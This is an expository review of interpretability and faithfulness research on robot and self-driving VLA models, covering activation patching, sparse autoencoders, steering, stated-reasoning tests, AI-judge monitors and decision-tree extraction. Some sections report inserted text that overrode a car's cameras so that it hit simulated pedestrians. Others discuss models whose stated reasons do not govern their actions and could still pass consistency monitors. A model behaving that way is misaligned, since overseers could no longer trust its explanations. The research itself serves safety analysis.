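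Grant and colleagues call the injected activity a "coordinate-bound motor program" and suggest that it explains why VLAs fail when objects move slightly. Ordinary tests of behaviour support this explanation better than the injections do. They cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own simulations, π0.5 failed one task from 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded from 23 and 20 layouts in the neighbouring batches of 25. These results suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on familiar positions, at least in these simulated tasks. The researchers did not run the test that would show whether it represents positions relative to the workspace or to other objects.

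### What π0.5 does with an instruction

When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs. It succeeded in 86.7% with the ordinary instruction, but the difference means little with so few runs. Probes on the late layers of each VLA identified the type of instruction, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. The network therefore contains information that distinguishes "do not" from an ordinary command, but π0.5 doesn't act on it. A probe could identify negation just by detecting the word "not", so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents what a prohibition means.

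π0.5 doesn't ignore language altogether. An empty instruction reduced its success from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks with different objects, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals. The researchers concluded that models use language mainly when the scene doesn't make the goal obvious. This fits the pattern across tasks, although a fall to 31.6% is still large for tasks whose goal is supposedly obvious.

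They also found where the instruction enters the network. They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a direction to the activations at the filler's positions in an early backbone layer. The direction was the average difference in activations between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler.

| Instruction and edit | π0.5 completes the chosen task |
|---|---|
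| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This result is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because adding the direction changes what the robot does and the controls rule out a general disturbance as the cause. Similar edits worked in three of the other four VLAs, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The edit supplies a goal when the instruction is missing, but the team did not test whether it could override a competing instruction.

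In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested which words in an instruction matter, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, swapped directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or removed the instruction. They then patched activations in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model. Naming an absent object had little effect on either model. Grant and colleagues likewise found that changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where π0.5's hand ended up.

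They also compared exact and approximate patching. For GR00T N1.7, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, so the estimates were nearly useless. When they swapped directions, approximate patching gave effects close to zero in several π0.5 layers where exact patching found large ones. An engineer who used only approximate patching on an untested model could not tell whether its estimates were reliable.

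In GR00T N1.7, a small change in activations can also have a large effect on movement. Swapping "left" and "right" barely changed the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest estimated effects on the model's movements. However, Wulff and Cangelosi did not run the robots. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original demonstration, so they could tell that reversing the direction affected the movement but not whether the robot would have gone the right way.

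### Splitting activations into features

Probes and concept vectors find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to produce a list of features without being told what they are. It is meant to undo superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. It turns a layer's activations a into a longer list of features f, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

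f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)  â = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active in each situation. The robotics studies mostly use a version that limits the number of active features directly, for example by keeping the 64 largest and setting the rest to zero.

The triangle described earlier stores "pedestrian", "wet road" and "vehicle behind" in two units. If an SAE uses the three directions as its weights and has no biases, it encodes a pedestrian alone, with activations (1, 0), as the features (1, 0, 0) and reconstructs the activations exactly. A pedestrian on a wet road gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). The SAE finds the right two features, but at half their true strength. It therefore reconstructs the activations as (0.25, 0.43), and a network that receives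 this reconstruction might not brake.

Researchers therefore replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot act on the result. Grant and colleagues trained over 520 SAEs and compared two ways of handling the planned movements. One processes the activations at each position separately, while the other first averages them over all positions and then gives every position the same reconstruction. The table shows average success in simulation.

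| Model | No SAE | Each position separately | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on averaged activations from π0.5 explained more than 95% of their variance (R² > 0.95). But averaging had already blurred the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, so the robot received the same mixture of activations at every stage.

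These failures also depend on how researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the network. If they keep the original activations and add only their changes to features, the success rate with the averaged SAE in single tests rises from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 2.0% to 82.0% for GR00T N1.5. This preserves the robot's performance partly because whatever the SAE missed stays in the network. The method is a sensible way to edit a feature, but researchers can't use it to show that the feature list is complete.

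Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found an even sharper contrast in the original OpenVLA. An SAE accounted for 99.9% of the variation in one middle layer's activity, but replacing that activity with the SAE's reconstruction cut success from 68% to zero. OpenVLA selects each component of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it select the wrong one. The model typically ended up outputting near-zero commands, which left the camera image unchanged and led to more near-zero commands. With π0.5, which outputs continuous values, their SAEs preserved at least 95% success at every layer they tested.

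Cirillo and colleagues also point out that an SAE may not contain the feature someone is looking for. An investigator who suspects that a car braked for a shadow could search thousands of features and find none for shadows, but this would not prove that the car ignored them.

### Removing one feature at a time

Researchers can name a language model's features relatively easily by looking at the words that activate them, but a robot's features correspond to movements. Jin and colleagues therefore identified key moments in the path of the robot's hand, grouped them into events such as grasping or releasing, and looked for features whose activity changed at those moments. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the five top-ranked features reduced the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, while removing random features made almost no difference.

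In other experiments, removing a single feature had either very little effect or far too much. In π0.5's backbone, removing a top-ranked feature lowered performance by at most 2.8 points on average, while in its action expert it lowered performance by 81 to 96 points. The researchers treat these collapses as a sign of general sensitivity, since features selected for one task did just as much damage to other tasks. An arm failing after a feature is removed therefore doesn't establish that the feature represented "grasp".

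Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% of the feature-and-task combinations they tested for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5 and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that several features often represent the same concept, so the others compensate when one is removed. A feature can therefore matter even if removing it changes nothing. In π0.5, some single features perfectly separated tasks that involved a concept, such as opening something, from tasks that did not. But in one set of tasks, removing features chosen because they were associated with concepts left the success rate at 93%, while removing a feature associated with the arm's movements reduced it by 14 percentage points.

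### Steering speed and height

Instead of deleting a feature, researchers can turn it up and see whether the robot does more of something. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without an SAE, by reading some of the connection strengths directly. The output of a feed-forward module is a sum

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

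where fᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights. Because the backbone began as a language model, its final stage can translate each list wᵢ into the words it makes more likely. One unit in a backbone model favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words or symbols followed a pattern, and found such units about as often after robot training as before it.

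The researchers then picked groups of units whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a set value. In simulation, the hand of a robot running OpenVLA moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a related model, fixing the "low" units lowered the hand's path, and fixing the "slow" units made the planned movements smaller. Fixing the "high" and "fast" units had little effect, possibly because the arm already moved high and fast by default. Fixing random units also had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than fixing activations.

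To compare all versions fairly in the "slow" test, Häon and colleagues let the arm carry out only the unsteered commands and recorded the commands each steered version would have given at the same moment. They therefore showed that steering changes the commands on a real camera feed, but not that a slowed arm would complete its task. In the height test, the arm did carry out the steered movements.

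Jin and colleagues used SAE features in π0.5 to make a simulated arm lift a bowl 6–7 centimetres higher while still completing every trial. Two features had this effect, one from their ranking and one from a random sample. Researchers can evidently find a useful control by steering and still not know what it represents.

### From simulated tasks to working robots

Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with short instructions and familiar scenes. The tests on real machines involved a few arms doing simple jobs and one small wheeled robot. Grant and colleagues tested injection on hardware with one model and one pair of tasks. Jin and colleagues scaled features in a real arm's network, which changed how closely the arm approached chip packets of the requested colour, but they could not reliably control which colour it went to. They also limited how strong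 their edits were because strong ones could cause large, dangerous movements. None of these studies examined a self-driving car in traffic or a robot that had injured someone.

The general methods should work on any network whose owner provides access to its activations, but the particular features and directions are less likely to carry over. Grant and colleagues trained an SAE on X-VLA's first layer using LIBERO, where it accounted for 99% of the variation in the layer's activations. In simulated tasks with a different arm, it accounted for only 34%, and SAEs for the middle layers did no better on those tasks than guessing the average. A manufacturer that updates its software or sells a robot for a new setting may therefore have to find the features again and repeat the tests.

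Grant and colleagues suggest rules for diagnosing failures in models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, engineers should suspect the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, they should suspect the backbone. These rules are a reasonable starting point, but they come mainly from failures that the researchers caused by injecting activations. A dirty camera lens could also send a robot confidently to the wrong place.

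## Tests of the reasons a robot states in words

Studying a network's activations takes special tools and access to its weights, but anyone can read the reasoning text that many VLAs write. If a car writes "stop for the pedestrian" and then brakes, researchers can test whether the stated reason is the real one by changing the words, or by removing the pedestrian from the camera images, and checking whether the car still brakes. Such tests on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, one of the most studied driving models, have given results that seem to contradict each other.

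### How the text reaches the steering

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods that give driving models some form of reasoning. Some models describe the scene, others work through perception, prediction and planning in a fixed order, and a few criticise and revise their first plan. Generating a long text can take more time than a moving car has, so some developers use reasoning text mainly in training. The finished model then writes little or nothing on the road, so an investigator has little or no text to check.

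The text can reach the planned path in several ways.

| Model | Text it writes | How the text can affect the path |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 | One sentence giving a decision and its cause | A separate action expert reads the activations for both the images and the sentence |
| AutoVLA | A longer chain of reasoning | The same language model then selects short pieces of movement, with the text as part of its input |
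| ORION | Answers about the scene, the important objects and the decision | The language model condenses images and answers into a block of numbers, from which a planner generates the path |

In all three designs, the part that produces the path also receives information from the cameras, so the path may or may not depend on the text. In another model, OmniDrive, the planning part never receives the text. Tang and colleagues warn that a text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

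*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA tried to give its models better explanations to learn from. Earlier datasets contained vague descriptions of the scene, and some of their explanations cited events from later in the recording. In NVIDIA's "Chain of Causation" dataset, each text explains one driving decision and mentions only the factors that motivated it. A model trained on these texts could still learn to write good explanations while choosing its path on some other basis.

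### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the road, and a car writes that the next lane is clear and changes lanes. If the text is faithful, the car should continue straight when someone removes the tree from the scene.

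One study used 200 driving scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's, even when its text had not improved or had become worse. Better driving is therefore poor evidence that a model's explanations have improved.

Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires that

p(path | images, text) = p(path | text)

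Under this standard, the images may affect the path only through the text, which seems too strict for a car. The words "nudge left" don't contain the exact curve of the road, so a car that met the standard would have to steer without seeing it. A more realistic requirement is that the text determines the manoeuvre and the images determine the details. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, but it can still use its cameras to follow the bend.

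Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, as *SIFT* (2026) points out for language models, so they have to approximate it with experiments. The most direct experiments resemble activation patching, but researchers replace words instead of activations.

### Three experiments on Alpamayo 1.5

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's sentence with one of their own at every planning step and kept all other inputs the same. The car drove on empty roads in CARLA, a driving simulator, so no obstacles affected its speed. As a control, they removed the model's own sentence and put it back by the same procedure. The planned path stayed exactly the same, so the procedure itself had no effect.

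| Inserted sentence | Change in distance planned for the next 2 s | d | Change in distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 m | 0 | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.60 | +0.2 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.98 | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −1.04 | −20.1 m |

The measure d divides the average change by how much the results vary. The first two changes in distance driven are too small to distinguish from zero, but the "stop" sentences clearly slowed the car. On a second empty route, the unaltered model got stuck in all four trials after writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the team inserted the "accelerate" sentence, the model finished the route every time.

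The team then put obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting the sentence saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted sentence. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The sentence had no effect when the obstacle was a stationary car in the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the cameras when an obstacle is hard to see. They regard the effects they measured as upper limits, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and its vision probably works less well in CARLA.

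ORION learned to drive in CARLA, so this problem doesn't apply to it. Its text affected its planned path, but not through the meaning of the words. Telling it to stop for a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made it plan to go about 0.2 metres further over the next three seconds. One of ORION's own texts shortened the planned path by 0.43 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts" shortened it by 0.82 metres.

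Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5. They used a recorded scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light, and inserted five conflicting texts calling for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. They also blocked the model's access to the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both. They plotted the five paths and judged by eye whether the paths spread apart. Alpamayo's never did, even without images or motion history. The paths of another model, OpenREAD, began to spread once the images were blocked.

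Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested far more scenes in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). For the Alpamayo models, they used 349 real driving events in the models' native input format. They edited each text in five ways and measured how far the path moved, averaged over all its points. Since a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the remainder as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

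| Edit | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0 | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 3 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Use another scene's decision | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 19 | 15 | 8 | −1 |
| Negate the decision | 18 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The AutoVLA and ORION columns come from a different set of 799 scenes. In a repeat on the Alpamayo scenes, deletion and filler again affected AutoVLA most. AutoVLA and ORION seem to depend mainly on having some normal-looking text, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its meaning.

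### Reconciling the results

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak. Much of this disagreement comes from their use of different scales, on which effects of about the same size can count as strong or weak. The pedestrian sentence shortened the plan by 0.35 metres, which gives a d of about −1 because the results also varied by about 0.35 metres. The other scale compares a shift with the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved the path by 3.28 metres on average, so a shift of 0.35 metres would score only 11%. This conversion is rough, because one team measured forward distance over two seconds and the other measured movement in any direction over the whole path.

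Neither measure shows whether an effect is dangerous. For Alpamayo R1, the pedestrian sentence shortened the plan by only 4 centimetres, yet d was −0.85, partly because the team calculated it from the averages of whole runs, which vary less. Blanking the cameras is so drastic that an effect a fifth as large can still matter. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which could be enough to hit something.

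The scenes differed too. On an empty road, little in the images conflicts with a command to stop, and the crash tests suggest that a large, obvious obstacle can cancel the text's influence. Simulated images probably weaken the cameras' influence further. Manalu and colleagues used recorded scenes, which are closest to the model's normal conditions, so their estimate is probably the best guide to ordinary driving.

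The result from Chembu and colleagues is harder to explain. Their scene, an open intersection with a green light, wasn't obviously busier than Nguyen's empty street, which also had a green light. They might have missed small effects, since a car at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, and a shift of a third of a metre would hardly show on a plot. But without images or motion history, the text was the main information left about what to do, and "turn left" and "turn right" still gave the same path. Perhaps the model fails without its usual inputs, or the inserted text didn't reach the action expert properly. In describing the experiment, the team doesn't mention a check such as reinserting the model's own sentence. Because they judged a single scene by eye, their result should not outweigh measurements from hundreds of scenes.

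The results of the two larger experiments are fairly consistent. Alpamayo 1.5's text can shift its path toward what the words mean, especially when the cameras show little. But deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so on most recorded scenes the model seems to plan much the same path without any text. If an investigator finds "stop for the pedestrian" in a log, the sentence may have contributed to the braking, but the car might well have braked without it.

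### Stated turns and actual paths

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the car's planned path matched the model's unedited text. In every scene where the model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, and in 66 of 74 on the second dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both about what chance would give.

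Road curvature could account for much of the Alpamayo result. If the team measured left and right from the direction the car was facing at the start, a bend would shift the end of the path even if the car stayed in its lane. Over a distance s on a bend of radius R, the sideways shift is roughly

s² / 2R

Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 96 metres in that time, so a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres moves the endpoint sideways by 4.6 metres, more than the width of a lane. A car could change lanes to the left on a road that bends right and still end up to the right of its original heading.

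*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a real case of this. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and it did, moving the car from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's starting direction because the lane curved right.

If most of Alpamayo's statements concern small moves like this, and roads bend left about as often as right, the endpoint test would give about 50% even for a model whose driving always matched its statements. In the first dataset, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 metres apart, compared with 1 centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5. This suggests AutoVLA's statements were mostly about full turns, which a slight bend in the road can't hide. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the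 words and the turn.

Yu and colleagues judged agreement by hand, using the video and the path. Of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 texts they judged sound, 74 matched the path. This figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre and leaves out faulty texts, so it can't replace the figure of 71 in 155, but it suggests the endpoint test understates how often Alpamayo's path matches its text.

Road curvature can't explain every mismatch. In one of Manalu's scenes, the model first wrote "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. After the team edited the truck out of the images, the model wrote "nudge left", but its path barely changed. The road was the same both times, so any bend affected both paths equally.

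### Whether the text describes the scene

That scene came from a test of whether the models' texts depend on the objects they mention. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which is good evidence that the models had been responding to something in the images when they named it. The new path did not always follow the new text, but the team doesn't report how often it failed to.

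Models also give reasons that don't match the scene. Yu and colleagues judged 50 of 150 Alpamayo 1.5 texts unreliable, and in 43 of those the scene did not support the stated reason. In one, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from the car ahead, but that car was in the next lane. The texts were reliable more often for following another car (40 of 52) than for changing lanes (16 of 42), where the model has to work out how the lanes connect and whether there is a gap. The team chose scenes for variety, so the rate of unreliable texts in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

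### Training the text and the path to agree

Developers can reward a model during training when its text and path match. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, but the released version of R1 was not. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why text affects 1.5 more than R1, although 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links for consistency, including whether the description fits the images, whether the justification supports the decision, and whether the path matches both. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received one reward for accurate paths and another for links that Pinocchio judged consistent.

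| Training reward | All links consistent | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

These results come from tests on about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on American ones. Pinocchio made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. However, Google's Gemini both labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and graded the final results, so part of the gain may reflect the particular way Gemini judges. Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the link.

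Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

Making the path depend more on the text also lets mistakes in the text affect the driving. The crash tests showed this for Alpamayo 1.5. Such mistakes have little effect on ORION because its driving doesn't depend on what its text means. Training for agreement may also make a model worse at explaining. Chembu and colleagues asked models questions about causes in driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 70.6% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo was built on. They suspect the reward for agreement taught Alpamayo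 to give only explanations that fit typical driving. This is a guess based on three models with different rewards, and nobody has retrained Alpamayo without that reward to check.

### Checking agreement on the road

A separate program can compare the text with the path while the car is driving and raise an alarm if they don't match. Yu and colleagues built three such monitors and tested them on the 100 sound texts, 26 of which did not match the path. They scored each monitor with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of mismatches that it catches):

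F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Monitor | F1 | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms on 91 safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of phrases and movements | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| AI judge with the text and the raw path | 0.56–0.62 | 5–6 | 28–44 |
| AI judge that also receives the car's position in its lane | 0.65–0.82 | 7 | 18–38 |

The ranges cover four different judges. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 given lane positions, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. Lane positions helped every judge, mainly by preventing the error with curved roads. The judges still did poorly on "keep distance" because they had no data on where the other cars were.

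Mismatches between a path and its text are a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match their text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths. But a text monitor can't be expected to catch a car that carries out a sound written plan in a dangerous way.

These monitors aren't ready to control a car. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and only one AI judge was about that fast. That judge had the lowest F1 with lane positions, at 0.65. Another scored 0.78 but typically took 3.75 seconds. The researchers also removed the unreliable third of the texts by hand, which a car would have to do automatically. NVIDIA has since released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which they did not test.

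Yu and colleagues describe a method by Wu and co-authors for choosing a robot arm's movements. The robot generates several possible movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model picks the one whose result best fits the written plan. The plan therefore has a definite role in the decision, since a different plan could lead to a different choice. The method doesn't explain how the robot came up with the plan.

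### Why agreement does not prove cause

Suppose two cars both write "pedestrian" whenever their cameras detect one. The first car brakes when its cameras detect a pedestrian, and the second brakes when its text contains the word. In normal driving, the text and the braking agree in both cars, so a monitor that compares them would never raise an alarm. The difference appears only if someone changes the text to "road clear" while a pedestrian is in view, because the first car still brakes and the second doesn't.

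ORION resembles the first car. Nguyen and colleagues compared each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed with what it did. ORION's text and actions agreed 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation, although the meaning of its text had no detectable influence on its actions. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still said to slow down. Judging the models by agreement alone would therefore have wrongly ranked ORION as more faithful.

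Tests that change the images can mislead in the same way. *Lost in Fog* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) added noise, fog and other disturbances to Alpamayo R1's camera images in 1,996 scenarios. It reports that the model's path moved 5.3 times as far when its stated reasons changed as when they didn't. A change in the stated reasons is therefore a useful warning, but a severe disturbance could change the reasons and the path separately.

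Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that is faithful in their strict sense always passes a perfect set of consistency checks. They also point out that an unfaithful model could pass, by writing consistent texts but computing its path in a way the texts don't describe. Consistency checks can therefore rule out some unfaithful explanations but can't confirm that an explanation is faithful.

Editing the text gives better evidence, but it still doesn't show what caused the robot to write it. If a shadow makes a car write "stop for the pedestrian" and the sentence then makes it brake, an engineer who edits the sentence will correctly find that it affects the braking. To discover that a shadow rather than a pedestrian prompted the sentence, the engineer also has to edit the shadow out of the images.

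## Controllers built or converted so that people can read them

Engineers can give a robot a controller that people can read, either by building one from the start or by converting a trained network. The controller's own steps are then the explanation, so nobody has to work out afterwards why an opaque network acted as it did. But the controller has to perform well enough to run the robot and be small enough for someone to follow, and these aims often conflict.

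### Copying a network into a decision tree

Researchers have been converting neural networks into rules since at least the early 1990s, according to Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle distinguished methods that derive rules from individual units and their weights from methods that learn rules only from the network's answers. The first kind would go wrong on network B, whose third unit is active when the car is safe. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 program, Trepan, was of the second kind. It ran a trained network on many inputs, including some that Trepan generated, and built a decision tree that gave the same answers.

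A robot's mistakes also affect which situations it meets next, so a tree that copies a network's answers well can still drift into trouble. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in a method called VIPER. It starts from a trained network and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and follows the network from then on. VIPER then repeats four steps:

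1. Run the current controller and record the situations it gets into. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, picking each situation with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new decision tree to the training set.

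At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. The weight in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network stays in control. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake. If the worst mistake on an empty road costs 1 point of reward and the worst mistake near a pedestrian costs 100, VIPER picks the pedestrian example 100 times as often.

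| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. The half-cheetah tree is too large for anyone to remember, but a person could still follow one decision, which would pass through only about 12 tests if the tree were balanced.

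None of these trees takes images as input. The Atari Pong tree uses a few numbers that other software extracts from the screen, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. In a robot with cameras, that software would often be a neural network.

### Rare situations

A tree can match a network almost all the time and still differ when it matters most. Network A brakes whenever the closing speed v is larger than the gap d. Suppose a tree learns to brake whenever the gap is under 4 metres.

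| Situation | v | d | Moments per 1,000 | Network A brakes? | Tree brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 2 | 10 | 900 | no | no |
| Reaching a queue | 5 | 3 | 98 | yes | yes |
| Fast approach | 12 | 8 | 2 | yes | no |

The tree agrees with the network 99.8% of the time, but in a fast approach the network brakes in time and the tree brakes too late. Replacing the network with the tree therefore makes the car less safe, though an engineer can then always say exactly why it did or didn't brake. If the network stays in charge and the tree only explains it, the car brakes in time, but the tree's explanation of the fast approach is wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of explanatory copy a surrogate model and treats it separately from policies that people can read directly.

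VIPER's weights help with this. If needless braking loses 1 point and failing to brake loses 100, fast approaches make up 1.8% of the training set instead of 0.2%. The tree might then test whether v is above 10 and brake whenever it is. But it would also brake at 12 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, where network A doesn't. An ordinary tree needs many tests to approximate the network's rule, because the network compares two numbers with each other and each of the tree's tests compares only one number with a fixed threshold.

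An engineer who knows that the difference between v and d matters can add v − d as an input, so that a single test is enough. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does something similar for cart-pole, using a hand-made measure of how urgently the pole needs correcting. Pruning also makes trees shorter. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes trees copied from networks and merges redundant branches after each cut. But a program that pruned the least-used branches first would start by removing the branch for fast approaches.

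### Finding and fixing a tree's mistakes

The decision tree for toy Pong had a perfect score in testing, but a verifier found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so the conversion had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the situations where the tree chose a bad action, added one test at the top of the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired controller never loses.

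Converting a network can therefore add faults but also make faults much easier to find. The researchers could not rule out other errors in the original network. In another comparison, they calculated how much the inputs to an Atari Pong controller could change before its action changed. This took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and timed out after an hour in the fifth.

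The proofs depend on having an accurate model of the game or machine. For cart-pole, the proof that the pole stays up covers only ten time steps and uses simplified physics. The network and its tree both scored perfectly on that task, but neither reliably brought the pole to rest. Bastani and colleagues had to copy a conventional controller instead of the network to get a tree that provably brought the pole to rest from a small range of starting positions.

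### Steering with nineteen units

Another option is to keep a neural network but make it very small. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, steered a car with 19 control units and 253 connections. To interpret the units, they plotted each one's activity against the steering angle and tracked its time constant, which sets how quickly it responds. A plot like this might show that a unit is active in left turns, but not that the unit causes them.

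Nineteen units have about 524,000 combinations of on and off, few enough for a computer to switch off every possible group of units and record how the steering changes. A network with thousands of units would have too many combinations to test this way.

The 19 control units receive only the 32 features that a convolutional network extracts from the camera image, and that network is as hard to read as any other. If a shadow produces the same 32 numbers as a kerb, the car will steer around the shadow, and studying the control units won't reveal why.

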